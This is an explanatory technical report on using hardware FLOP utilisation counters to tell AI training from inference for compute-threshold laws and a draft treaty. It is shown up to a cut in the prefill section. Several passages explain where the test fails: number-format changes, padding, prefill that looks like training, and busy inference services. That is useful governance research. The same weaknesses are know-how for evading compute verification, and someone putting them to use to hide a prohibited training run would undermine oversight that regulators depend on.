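# Hardware FLOP utilisation as a test for telling AI training from inference, and how easily it can be gamed

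## Why a verifier needs to tell training from inference

Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that the chip actually achieves. Engineers use figures like this to see how much of an expensive machine's capacity they are wasting. People who work on AI governance are interested in utilisation because it might reveal what a data centre is doing.

Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference means running the finished model to get answers. The same chips can do either. Several laws, and some much more ambitious proposals, attach duties or bans to training and leave inference mostly alone. A verifier (the party that checks what the chips are doing, whether a cloud provider, a regulator or a treaty body) therefore has to know which of the two is running.

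### The rules that depend on it

Most of these rules count floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, explains that this measure appeals to lawmakers because it tracks a model's performance reasonably well, developers can estimate it before a run begins, and the thresholds are high enough to leave universities and small firms alone. But training compute is a rough proxy for danger, and the article recommends it only as a filter that triggers a closer look.

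The United States set the first such threshold in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required reporting of training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and no fixed federal threshold has replaced it. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that a more recent order from the Trump administration sets up a voluntary regime for frontier models but lets the director of the National Security Agency decide the amount of compute. Congress still had only competing drafts in early November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

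California, New York and Illinois have acted without the federal government, enacting laws that define a frontier model by the old 10^26 FLOP figure. California's has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Illinois's takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many of its duties starting a year later. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. General-purpose models above it are presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and face further obligations.

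Developers mostly check their own compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the arrangements it examined in the EU, the US and the UK included an independent technical way to confirm a reported figure, or to confirm that a developer had disclosed every run it should have. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, but according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, they cover compliance with the act and a company's internal controls, which falls short of an independent count of operations.

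Metering every FLOP in a data centre would not fix this. A single inference request takes far less compute than a training run, but a popular model answers a huge number of requests, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that their cumulative compute can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude. A reading of 10^26 FLOP could therefore come from training a new frontier model or from running a popular chatbot.

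*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud providers have each large customer declare what its chips are for, then check the declaration by classifying the workload as design, training, enhancement (such as fine-tuning) or deployment. It estimated that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy around 60,000 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, for 90 days at 34% of peak. (The peak rate given below yields roughly 38,000 chips, so the estimate seems to assume a lower peak.) A customer could also use the same chips to serve users for those 90 days, and the bill would show the same number of chips and hours.

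Providers do not normally have permission to look at a customer's code or data, so they must tell training from inference using outward evidence, such as power draw, traffic between machines and how busy the chips are. The scheme is also weaker where the developer owns the data centre, since provider and customer are then the same company.

The distinction matters far more under the treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the advance of AI capabilities. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than the 3×10^24 they give for DeepSeek-V3, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Existing models could keep running,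 but none could receive more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

Monitoring in those facilities starts with working out whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. The draft lists inspectors, cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work as possible methods. It would also let the treaty's technical body limit the FLOP/s (operations per second) or memory bandwidth of chips, expressly to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. Where no method gives enough assurance, the chips must be switched off. A poor test can therefore miss a secret training run or cause the shutdown of services that the treaty is meant to protect.

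The authors are lenient toward inference because, in August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. They accept that controls would have to cover inference as well once a model could cause catastrophe just by running, or could substantially automate AI research. Telling training from inference would then no longer be enough.

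The legal distinction between training and inference does not always match the technical one, either. The EU counts compute from every activity meant to improve a model before release, including generating synthetic data. This involves running one model to write text that another will learn from, which is technically inference, so even a perfect detector of training would leave it out of the count.

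### What the chips do in each case

A language model has N weights, or parameters, and processes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each training step uses a large batch of tokens, often millions in a big run, and has three parts.

In the forward pass, the model processes the batch and predicts the next token at each position. Nearly all of the model's N weights are used once per token, in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes about 2N FLOP per token.

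The backward pass works out how each weight contributed to the error in those predictions. The software goes through the model's layers from last to first and makes two calculations at each. One gives the effect on the error of a small change in the layer's weights. The other gives the effect of a small change in the layer's inputs, which the software uses in its calculations for the preceding layer. Each calculation takes about as many FLOP as the layer's forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4N FLOP per token and training as a whole takes about 6N.

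The optimizer update then uses the results from the whole batch to change the weights. It happens once per step, however many tokens the step contained, so it adds very little arithmetic. With a batch of a million tokens, the two passes take about six million operations per weight, and the update adds something like a dozen. In a large cluster, the chips must also combine their results before the weights can change, which is one reason training needs fast connections between them. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest connecting chips with cables too slow for training.

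An inference request consists only of forward passes, with no backward pass or optimizer update. It runs in two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results for later use. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, with a separate forward pass for each new token because each depends on the one before it. Both phases take about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters.

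These counts are approximate because they leave out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, N should include only the weights in use. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion FLOP, or 6.3×10^24, which is under the EU's threshold and well over the draft treaty's. Serving the same model takes about 140 billion FLOP per token, so after 45 trillion tokens of prompts and answers, inference has used as much compute as training did.

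The cleanest test would be to watch for the optimizer update, since a model whose weights never change is not in training. Heim and colleagues considered having a monitor look for writes to the part of memory that holds the weights. They thought a customer would find this check difficult to evade, because efficient training has to change the weights there, but they rated it as not currently possible. That leaves a verifier with indirect signs, one of which comes from the balance between memory access and arithmetic.

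### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

A chip must fetch a weight from memory before it can calculate with it, and fetching is slow compared with arithmetic. How much this slows a job depends on the job's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves from memory. If the intensity is low, the arithmetic units spend most of their time idle while data arrives. Arithmetic becomes the limit when the intensity is high enough that data arrives faster than the units can use it.

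Engineers put the two limits together in what they call the roofline model:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph with intensity on the horizontal axis, this gives a line that slopes upward and then turns flat. The corner is where the limit changes from memory to arithmetic. The H100 has a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s for dense 16-bit arithmetic ("dense" means that the chip does not skip zeros), and its memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The corner is at the ratio of these two rates, about 295 operations per byte.

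Decode for a single user falls far short of that. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes, and the chip does two operations with it for each token, so the intensity is about one operation per byte. A model with 8 billion weights is small enough to fit on one H100. Reading all 16 billion bytes takes nearly 5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token would take under 0.02 milliseconds at peak rate. The chip can therefore reach only about a third of one percent of its peak, and adding arithmetic hardware would not speed up decode.

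Companies that serve models at scale partly get around this by batching, or handling many users' requests together. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for the whole batch, so 50 simultaneous requests give about 50 operations per byte. If the chip had to read only the weights, it would reach the corner at roughly 295 simultaneous requests. In practice it needs more, if it gets there at all, because it also has to read the stored results from prefill separately for each request.

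Training is compute-bound for most of each step, because a chip processes thousands of tokens in one pass and uses each weight it fetches for all of them. The optimizer update is an exception, since it reads and writes a lot of data for very little arithmetic, but it is brief. Prefill is hard to tell from training on this basis because it is also compute-bound, even though it is inference. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the chip can use each weight 2,000 times per read.

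In their table of signals that a provider could observe, Heim and colleagues expected the utilisation of a chip's cores to stay constant in training and vary in inference. The roofline suggests a simpler test, based on the level of utilisation rather than its steadiness. Decode spends much of its time waiting on memory, so training should keep the arithmetic units busier than inference does, and measuring how busy they are might reveal which of the two is running.

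## What hardware FLOP utilisation measures, and how it differs from model FLOP utilisation

Engineers have two standard figures for how busy a chip's arithmetic units are, and they differ in which operations they count. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires. HFU counts every operation the chips carry out, including any they do twice. Both figures divide by the chips' peak FLOP/s:

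MFU = (FLOP the model requires per token × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

HFU = (FLOP the chips carry out per second) / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Both definitions go back to the April 2022 paper in which Google researchers introduced PaLM, a large language model. A month later, *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, by Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues at NVIDIA (2022), adopted them to show how much work was wasted by recomputation, a common memory-saving technique. Recomputation is the main reason the two figures differ.

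### Recomputation

During the forward pass, each layer of a model produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory. Korthikanti and colleagues studied four models with between 22 billion and a trillion parameters, using NVIDIA A100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Even split across several chips, none of the models would have fitted with all its activations stored. Developers therefore often discard most activations and recompute them during the backward pass by repeating the forward pass a layer or so at a time.

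Repeating the whole forward pass adds about 2N FLOP per token, which raises the total from 6N to 8N. The extra operations don't improve the model, so MFU excludes them.

A model with 70 billion parameters might process 960,000 tokens per second while training on 1,024 H100s. Each token requires 6N, or 420 billion, FLOP, so the model needs about 4.03×10^17 FLOP/s. The chips have a combined peak of 1,024 × 989 trillion, or 1.01×10^18, FLOP/s, so MFU is about 40%. If the software recomputes the whole forward pass, the chips carry out 560 billion FLOP per token, or 5.38×10^17 FLOP/s, and HFU is about 53%. Without recomputation, both figures would be 40% at the same token rate.

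Korthikanti and colleagues reduced recomputation by repeating only part of attention, the step that compares tokens with one another. They chose that part because its results take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic to reproduce. Together with another memory-saving technique, this raised the MFU of a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100s from 42.1% to 54.2%. HFU would have barely changed. The slower run used full recomputation, which increases the operation count by about a third and puts its HFU at roughly 56%, compared with roughly 55% for the faster run. The chips performed operations at about the same rate in both runs, but the faster run processed 29% more tokens in the same time.

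With so little recomputation left, their two figures nearly coincide: 56.3% MFU and 57.0% HFU for the trillion-parameter model. (The operation counts in their appendix imply a gap only a third as large, so the published HFU values look slightly too high.)

MFU is usually more useful to an engineer because it tracks training speed. A verifier who only wants to know whether the arithmetic units are heavily used might prefer HFU, though in practice there isn't much of a choice.

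### Why a verifier outside the job cannot read MFU

To calculate MFU, someone has to know how many FLOP the model requires per token and how many tokens it processes per second. A cloud provider that cannot look at a customer's code or data knows neither.

*CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for the systems that train and serve language models, shows how much information the calculation takes. Its software reads a "workload card" that lists the model's architecture, batch size, sequence length, chip type, number of chips and the phase of the workload. The phase matters because a training token takes about 6N FLOP and an inference token about 2N. A verifier would therefore need to know whether the chips are running training or inference before calculating MFU, but that is what the verifier is trying to find out.

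Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their "experts", or groups of weights, for each token, so the calculation also requires the number of experts in use. A verifier can get this number from the model's configuration file, but would have to guess it without the file. *MoE-CAP* (2024), a benchmark for such models, takes the number from the file, and its result is within 0.05% of what a profiler measures.

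The MFU a developer reports depends on conventions that differ between teams. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, tells its customers that 6N FLOP per token is a good approximation but leaves out attention. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) includes attention. For a model with 8 billion parameters and sequences of 8,192 tokens, its formula gives 57.9 billion FLOP per token, compared with 48.2 billion for 6N, so the same run would have an MFU a fifth higher with the paper's formula.

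Attention's share of the operations varies a lot between models. In three small models that *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes, the core of attention accounts for 15% to 27% of the operations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves attention out of its count because it came to only about 2% in the main training run.

Teams also count attention differently. A language model compares each token only with earlier ones, so about half of all possible comparisons are unnecessary. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that some widely used formulas count the unnecessary half and others don't. MFU also depends on the period over which a team averages it. Beam's was 21% while training ran steadily and 18% once the team included the slow periods after restarts. None of these teams is cheating, but a verifier would need to know their conventions to compare their numbers.

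MFU is hard to collect even when the people running the clusters and the people using them work for the same company. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a set of NVIDIA's own clusters and found that workloads making up only about 20% of GPU-hours had been set up to report MFU.

HFU doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on what the chips did. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a governance proposal, describes hypothetical chips with built-in meters for clock cycles or other signs of activity. A verifier could use these meters without seeing anyone's code or data. NVIDIA's chips already have roughly similar counters, which the company added to help engineers find wasted capacity.

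HFU can be calculated without knowing anything about the model, but for the same reason it provides very little information about the model. In the 70-billion-parameter example, an HFU of 53% means that each chip carries out about 525 trillion FLOP/s. The chip could be training the model with full recomputation at about 940 tokens per second, training it without recomputation at 1,250 tokens per second, or running inference, reading prompts at 3,750 tokens per second.

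### Estimating HFU from two counters

Pedersen and colleagues built their method, Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU), to find inefficient jobs across large numbers of chips, not for AI governance. But it has the properties a verifier would want. It works without changing the customer's software or knowing anything about the model, and it needs only two readings from each chip.

An H100 has 132 processing blocks called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Each one contains Tensor Cores, which only multiply small blocks of matrices, and CUDA cores, which do general arithmetic. Per clock cycle, the Tensor Cores in one SM can do 4,096 operations on 16-bit numbers, while its CUDA cores can do 256 on 32-bit numbers. Since language models consist almost entirely of matrix multiplication, Tensor Core activity is a good stand-in for the activity of the whole chip.

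The first reading is tensor pipe activity, the fraction of clock cycles in which the Tensor Cores are active. The chip counts active and total cycles over a short interval and reports the ratio. This ratio estimates the chip's operations per cycle as a share of its maximum.

Peak FLOP/s is a rate per second, though, and a second does not always contain the same number of cycles. Chips slow their clocks when they draw too much power or get too hot. At a lower clock each cycle still does as much work, but there are fewer of them. The second reading is therefore the current clock speed, and the estimate is:

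OFU = tensor pipe activity × (current clock speed / maximum clock speed)

Averaging this over all the chips and over time gives one figure for the job. If the Tensor Cores in the 70-billion-parameter example were active in 72% of cycles, and the chips ran at 1,350 MHz out of a maximum of 1,830 MHz, OFU would be 0.72 × 1,350 / 1,830, or 53%.

Leaving out the clock speed can noticeably change the utilisation figure. *Profiling*, the documentation for NVIDIA's monitoring software, gives an example in which a test program on an A100 shows tensor pipe activity of about 93% while achieving about 253 trillion FLOP/s, or about 81% of the chip's peak of 312 trillion. The example does not list the clock speed, but the clock was probably running below its maximum.

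OFU, which Pedersen and colleagues present as an estimate of MFU, is closer to an estimate of HFU, because the Tensor Cores are just as active when they repeat an operation as when they do it for the first time. In one of their cases, a job training a model to generate images and video on 256 GB200s, a newer NVIDIA chip, reported an MFU of 26%, while the counters gave 34%. The team found that the training software had not counted recomputation, and adding it raised the reported figure to 33%. Under the definitions of 2022, 26% was the correct MFU and 33% is the HFU, although the team describes the change as fixing a mistake in the MFU.

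The name can also be confusing. *Revealing the Challenges of Attention-FFN Disaggregation for Modern MoE Models* (2026) uses "OFU" for operator FLOPS utilisation, which measures the share of peak FLOPS a chip reaches while running a particular operation. HFU is that figure multiplied by the share of time the operation is active. A chip that reaches 60% of peak while multiplying matrices, but spends half its time waiting for other chips, has an HFU of 30%.

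Tensor activity is averaged across SMs and over time, so the same figure can describe different patterns of use. According to NVIDIA's documentation, 20% could mean that a fifth of the SMs are running at full capacity, that all of them are running at a fifth of capacity, or that all of them are running at full capacity for a fifth of the time. The monitoring software takes a reading every second by default, and can take one as often as every tenth of a second. At the shorter interval, pauses of a few tenths of a second would show, but much shorter ones would be averaged out.

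A verifier also cannot tell from a low average what caused it. Pedersen and colleagues describe a training job for a robotics model on 256 H100s whose OFU was lower than the team expected. Someone had left on a debugging option that made the chips spend most of each training step waiting for slow checks on ordinary processors. Once the team removed it, OFU rose by a factor of 2.5. Until then, a verifier would have seen a low reading from an honest training run.

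### How accurate the estimate is

Pedersen and colleagues first tested OFU on individual matrix multiplications, where the matrix sizes determine the exact number of operations. They tested three number formats on the H100 and four on the GB200. For each format, they ran 500 multiplications of random size, each for five minutes.

The raw estimate was usually 1 or 2 percentage points too high, because the chips pad matrices with zeros and then do arithmetic on the padding. After a correction for this, 95% to 100% of estimates were within 2 points of the true figure, depending on the chip and number format. For 16-bit numbers on the H100, the average error fell from 1.9 points to 0.06.

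The team made the correction by rerunning each multiplication under a profiler that counted the operations. A verifier outside the job could not do that, but wouldn't need to, because the chip does carry out the operations on padding and HFU should include them. Counting them is an error only if the aim is to recover MFU.

OFU and reported MFU agreed much less closely on real training jobs. The team compared them for 608 jobs that an NVIDIA research group ran on H100s in late summer 2025, using between 8 and 5,888 chips each. The averages across all jobs were nearly identical, at 25.0% and 25.1%. But for individual jobs the two measures differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, and in about one job in fifteen they differed by more than 20. The correlation was only r = 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

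The largest disagreements came from errors in the reported MFU. One job, which was training a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 288 chips, had a reported MFU of 54.27%. That made it look like one of the company's most efficient jobs, but the counters showed 25.58%. The model compressed each token's representation from 2,048 numbers to 512 before passing it to the experts, but the training software calculated the experts' work as if they received all 2,048. This inflated the operation count about threefold, and the corrected MFU was 18.45%.

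That is still 7 points below the counters' figure. Padding or recomputation could account for at least some of the gap, since both make the chips do work the model doesn't require. The developer's own software was off by a factor of three, and the counters showed that something was wrong without any information about the model.

The team found a similar mistake in a group of jobs whose models mixed several kinds of layer. The software treated every layer as the same kind, so it reported 24.51% when the counters showed 15.56%. After a fix, its figures for runs of a similar model were within about one percentage point of the counters.

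When the team left out the 82 jobs with these two mistakes, the correlation rose to r = 0.78. The paper's abstract gives this figure for all 608 jobs, but it applies only to the 526 that remained. Leaving out jobs with a known fault is reasonable, but it makes the agreement look slightly better than it was, because the team looked for faults where the two figures disagreed most. A wrong MFU that happened to match the counters would have stayed in. Even in the remaining jobs, the two figures differed by more than 10 points in one job out of six.

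Agreement was better for large jobs, which are the ones a verifier cares about. For jobs on 768 chips or more, the average difference was below 5 points at every size. The team also followed a training run on 6,144 GB200s for 711 hours. The moment-to-moment correlation was about 0.72, but it rose to 0.977 when they averaged over each of the 174 jobs in the run.

All of this evidence comes from training. Pedersen and colleagues intend OFU to cover inference as well, and the tests on single multiplications are relevant to both, but they did not compare the counters with a known figure for any real inference service. A verifier trying to tell training from inference would therefore rely on readings that NVIDIA has validated only for training.

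### Where the errors come from

Padding causes the largest error in the controlled tests. The software divides each matrix into tiles of a fixed size. If the last row of tiles is only partly full, the software fills the rest with zeros, and the chip multiplies those as well. For example, if the tiles are 128 rows high, a matrix with 4,100 rows needs 33 rows of tiles, which hold 4,224 rows, so about 3% of the work is extra.

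For large square matrices whose dimensions are multiples of 128, Pedersen and colleagues found 2% to 3% extra operations on average and about 9% at most. Less convenient dimensions gave about 5% on average and 12% at most. With matrices under 512 on a side, the extra could exceed 50%, but big training runs rarely use matrices that small. Decode might be affected more, because it multiplies a large weight matrix by a very thin one with one row per request, so a small batch would leave most of a tile empty. The reading for decode could then be several times too high, though the true figure would be very low.

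The chip averages its tensor pipe activity over the whole interval between readings, but reports its clock speed only at the moment of each reading. During one long multiplication on an H100, the clock moved between about 1,200 and 1,560 MHz, so a single reading can be well off, but the errors mostly cancel out. In a 50-minute test on a GB200, reading the counters only once every 30 seconds changed the average by less than a quarter of a percentage point. Readings should be no more than 30 seconds apart, because the chip averages tensor pipe activity over 30 seconds at most.

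Hardware FLOP utilisation does not count work done outside the Tensor Cores. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, uses the CUDA cores for operations such as normalising values and converting scores into probabilities. But these make up only 0.2% of the operations in a typical transformer layer, and matrix multiplication makes up the other 99.8%, according to earlier research that Pedersen and colleagues cite. The standard formulas for MFU also leave out that 0.2%.

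Chips can do more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits, and an H100's peak is twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Tensor pipe activity measures the share of cycles in use whatever the format, so a verifier can get a percentage without knowing the format. But that percentage still depends on the format, which has nothing to do with whether the job is training. If the 70-billion-parameter job switched to 8-bit numbers and kept the same token rate, its HFU would fall from 53% to about 27%.

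Something similar happened in the run on 6,144 GB200s. It normally used a mixture of 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but the developers sometimes switched to only 16-bit numbers while they looked for bugs. The chips still did roughly the same amount of arithmetic per second, but OFU went up because they needed more cycles to do it in 16-bit.

The number format also matters when converting utilisation into total FLOP to compare with a legal threshold. At 53% of peak for 90 days, 1,024 H100s carry out about 4.2×10^24 FLOP with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. Someone with only the two counters cannot tell which format was used.

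Developers sometimes use a single peak to measure runs in different number formats. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* reports the throughput of a 4-bit run as a percentage of the 16-bit peak. This makes training speeds easy to compare, but the paper states that the result does not measure how busy the Tensor Cores are. A verifier who mistook it for HFU would overestimate utilisation, and the figure could in principle exceed 100%.

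Using the wrong peak figure from a chip's specifications also distorts both measures. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, twice the 989 trillion used in the examples here. The higher figure assumes sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in a matrix if they follow a regular pattern. Ordinary training does not use sparsity, and CoreWeave tells its customers to divide by the lower, dense figure. Dividing by the higher figure would give the 70-billion-parameter job an MFU of 20% and an HFU of 27%.

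OFU avoids this problem because its formula doesn't use peak FLOP/s, but it does use a maximum clock speed, which can also be wrong. Most of an H100 can run at up to 1,980 MHz, but its Tensor Cores reach only 1,830 MHz in the formats that AI models use. The published dense peak confirms that 1,830 MHz is correct, since 132 SMs each doing 4,096 operations per cycle at that speed give 989 trillion FLOP/s. Using 1,980 MHz would lower the HFU in the example from 53% to 49%. NVIDIA has not published a separate Tensor Core clock speed for the GB200, so Pedersen and colleagues used the chip's general maximum, which does reproduce its published peak.

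### Why "GPU utilization" is a different measure

The utilisation figure that most people see is different from those above. NVIDIA's standard command-line tool, nvidia-smi, shows a percentage called "GPU utilization", and PyTorch, the most widely used software for building AI models, returns the same number through its *torch.cuda.utilization* function. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines it as the percentage of time in which at least one kernel was running. A kernel is any program that runs on the GPU. The figure doesn't measure how much of the chip the kernel uses, so a tiny kernel that kept a single SM occupied would produce a reading of 100% if it ran without a break.

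The name has probably misled many people. Uptime Institute's *GPU utilization is a confusing metric* (2025) reports that many AI teams do not know how well they use their chips and often assume they use them better than they do. *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025) describes the same problem in software that assigns several jobs to one chip. Most of these schedulers rely on utilisation metrics, and the one from nvidia-smi does not show how much of the chip is free.

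NVIDIA's monitoring software offers more detailed readings, but most of them also count a chip as busy while it waits for data:

| Reading | What it measures | Does waiting for memory count as busy? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | Share of time in which at least one kernel was running | Yes |
| SM activity | Share of time in which an SM had at least one group of threads to work on, averaged over all SMs | Yes |
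| SM occupancy | Number of thread groups present on an SM, as a share of the maximum | Yes |
| Tensor pipe activity | Share of cycles in which the Tensor Cores were working | No |

Occupancy is especially easy to misread. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) explains that engineers divide it by either of two maximums, which often differ by a factor of about five. A kernel could score 18% against one maximum and 90% against the other.

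HFU is better than "GPU utilization" for separating training from inference because it doesn't count waiting as busy time. A chip that generates text for a single user nearly always has a kernel running, so its "GPU utilization" can be close to 100%, as it would be in training. But its HFU is only about a third of one percent, because it is mostly waiting for data from memory.

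## Utilisation in training and in inference

A well-tuned training run uses around half of a chip's peak FLOP/s, while generating text for a single user uses less than one percent. A verifier could easily tell these extremes apart, but real readings fall between them and overlap, because companies serve many users from each chip and plenty of training runs are badly tuned.

### Large training runs

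Google reported an MFU of 46.2% and an HFU of 57.8% for PaLM in 2022. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, had an MFU of 38% to 43%. In May 2025, Uptime Institute put well-optimised training at 35% to 45% and described anything above 50% as state of the art.

Later figures vary more widely. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports an average of 558 trillion FLOP/s per H100 across its runs, or 56% of peak. The 21% in the *Beam Model Technical Report* comes from B300s, a newer NVIDIA chip with a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. Each B300 did about 470 trillion useful FLOP/s, less than an H100 did in *Deep Ignorance*. The comparison is rough because the models are different, but a faster chip can have lower utilisation if the rest of the system doesn't keep up.

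Small models often have low utilisation because each step gives the chip too little arithmetic. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports an MFU of 12.4% for a Romanian language model with 160 million parameters on four H100s. Recommender models can be lower still, since most of their parameters sit in large lookup tables that need hardly any arithmetic. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) reports 1.43% for one trained on six A800s. These cases matter less to a verifier because no compute threshold would cover models this small.

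Low training utilisation on NVIDIA's own clusters is a more serious problem for the test. In the fleet review by Pedersen and colleagues, training averaged an MFU of about 20% over two weeks, compared with the 35% to 50% that engineers consider healthy. Only a minority of workloads reported an MFU. Teams that set up reporting probably pay more attention to efficiency than those that don't, so the true average may have been lower.

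Larger jobs did not reliably have higher utilisation. Among the team's 608 H100 jobs, the 49 that used 1,024 chips had an average MFU of 35.0%, while the ten on 1,536 chips averaged 12.4% and the nine largest, on 5,888 chips, averaged 13.6%. For the 1,536-chip and 5,888-chip jobs, the hardware counters differed from the MFU figures by an average of only 0.3 and 1.5 percentage points, so the low values were not reporting mistakes. A verifier who expected large training runs to show 40% would have missed the largest jobs in the sample.

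### Why training falls short of peak

Power limits lower a chip's clock speed, which keeps utilisation below 100% even for a fully efficient job. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) tested an H200, which has the same arithmetic units as an H100 but faster memory. Under a 600-watt limit, the chip ran large matrix multiplications at 1.5 to 1.6 GHz. The official peak is based on 1.83 GHz, so a job that used the Tensor Cores in every cycle would reach only 82% to 87% of peak. *Deep Ignorance* cites a similar practical maximum for the H100 of 794.5 trillion FLOP/s, about 80% of peak.

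Splitting a model across many chips lowers utilisation further. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that communication takes 10% to 15% of the time on 64 GPUs. Developers may also divide the model's layers among groups of chips, which pass each batch along like an assembly line. The later groups are idle at the start of a batch, and the earlier ones are idle at the end. The guide estimates this loss at 15% to 25% with four groups. Together, the two losses reduce utilisation from the practical maximum of 80% to between 51% and 61%, which is close to the best published figures.

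Many runs lose much more than this. According to the same guide, scattering a job across a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower because of network congestion. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) describes workloads that spent most of their running time on communication. Doing arithmetic during communication helped, but the network was still the bottleneck.

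Hardware failures lower the average further. According to Uptime Institute, Meta had 419 component failures in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. The institute also estimates that training servers run only about 80% of the time. A job that runs at 40% utilisation would therefore average 32% over a month, including idle time.

### The ceiling on decode

Decode has a much lower ceiling, and better engineering of the arithmetic cannot raise it. Since a batch of B requests gives about B operations per byte with 16-bit weights, and an H100 needs about 295, there is a simple limit, which applies until it reaches 100%:

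highest possible utilisation = B / 295

A batch of 32 requests cannot exceed about 11%, and a batch of 64 cannot exceed about 22%.

Reading the stored context of each request lowers these limits. Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, stores about 131 kilobytes for every token of context. If 32 users each have a context of 8,190 tokens, an H100 must read 34 gigabytes of context and 16 gigabytes of weights to produce one new token for each user, which takes about 15 milliseconds. At peak it could do 15 trillion operations in that time, but it needs only 0.65 trillion, including those for comparing tokens, so the limit on utilisation falls from 11% to 4.4%.

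A larger batch barely raises utilisation, because each new request adds about a gigabyte of context. At this context length, utilisation would approach but never exceed 6.4% as the batch grew. Short contexts allow much higher utilisation. With 1,000 tokens per user, about 490 requests would fill the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, and the ceiling would be about 34%.

MFU also depends on the type of chip. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) works through a case with 64 requests on an H20, which NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. Decode does about 11 operations per byte in this case. The H20's arithmetic is slow relative to its memory, so it needs only 74 operations per byte to reach its peak, and its MFU is 12% when it uses 80% of its memory bandwidth. An H100 would have an MFU of 3% under the same conditions.

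*SPAD* (2025) simulated a language model with 176 billion parameters on H100s to test how much arithmetic hardware decode needs. Decode took only about 2% longer when the number of SMs was reduced from 132 to 108.

### What counters show during decode

The ceilings above apply to useful operations, but hardware counters also include padding, which can be substantial in decode. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* measured individual matrix multiplications on a version of the H100 with faster memory. At batch sizes of one to eight, the multiplications used about 8% of the chip's arithmetic capacity and 64% of its memory bandwidth. For one multiplication with a single request, the counter showed 6.9% of arithmetic capacity in use, but the paper calculates that useful work used only 0.11%, because the chip's matrix instruction handles 64 rows at a time and only one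 row contained real data.

The amount of padding is uncertain. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* counted the operations an H200 carried out for a single request and found about eight, not 64, for every useful one.

Readings for larger batches are harder to interpret. With 32 requests, *Dissecting GPU Utilization* recorded 52% for Llama-3-8B and about 72% for two larger models. Useful work could not have exceeded about 15% on that chip, and padding 32 rows to 64 would only double that figure. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because the counter measures whichever part of an SM is busiest, whether or not that is the Tensor Cores. The readings also cover only the main matrix multiplications, which took less than half the running time for one of the two larger models.

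*HAWK* (2026) measured Tensor Core utilisation more directly and found that, with 32 requests, it was 35% during one of the main matrix multiplications and 22% during attention. These figures are two to three times the H100's ceiling of 11% for useful work, though differences between chips may explain some of the gap. An ordinary chatbot could therefore have a higher reading than many of NVIDIA's training jobs.

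### Prefill and complete services

Prefill has no comparable ceiling. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the chip does nearly seven times the operations per byte needed to reach its peak. Prefill uses the same matrix multiplications as the forward pass of training, but with fewer interruptions because it has no optimizer update and doesn't have to combine results across thousands of chips, so it can keep the arithmetic units busier than training does.

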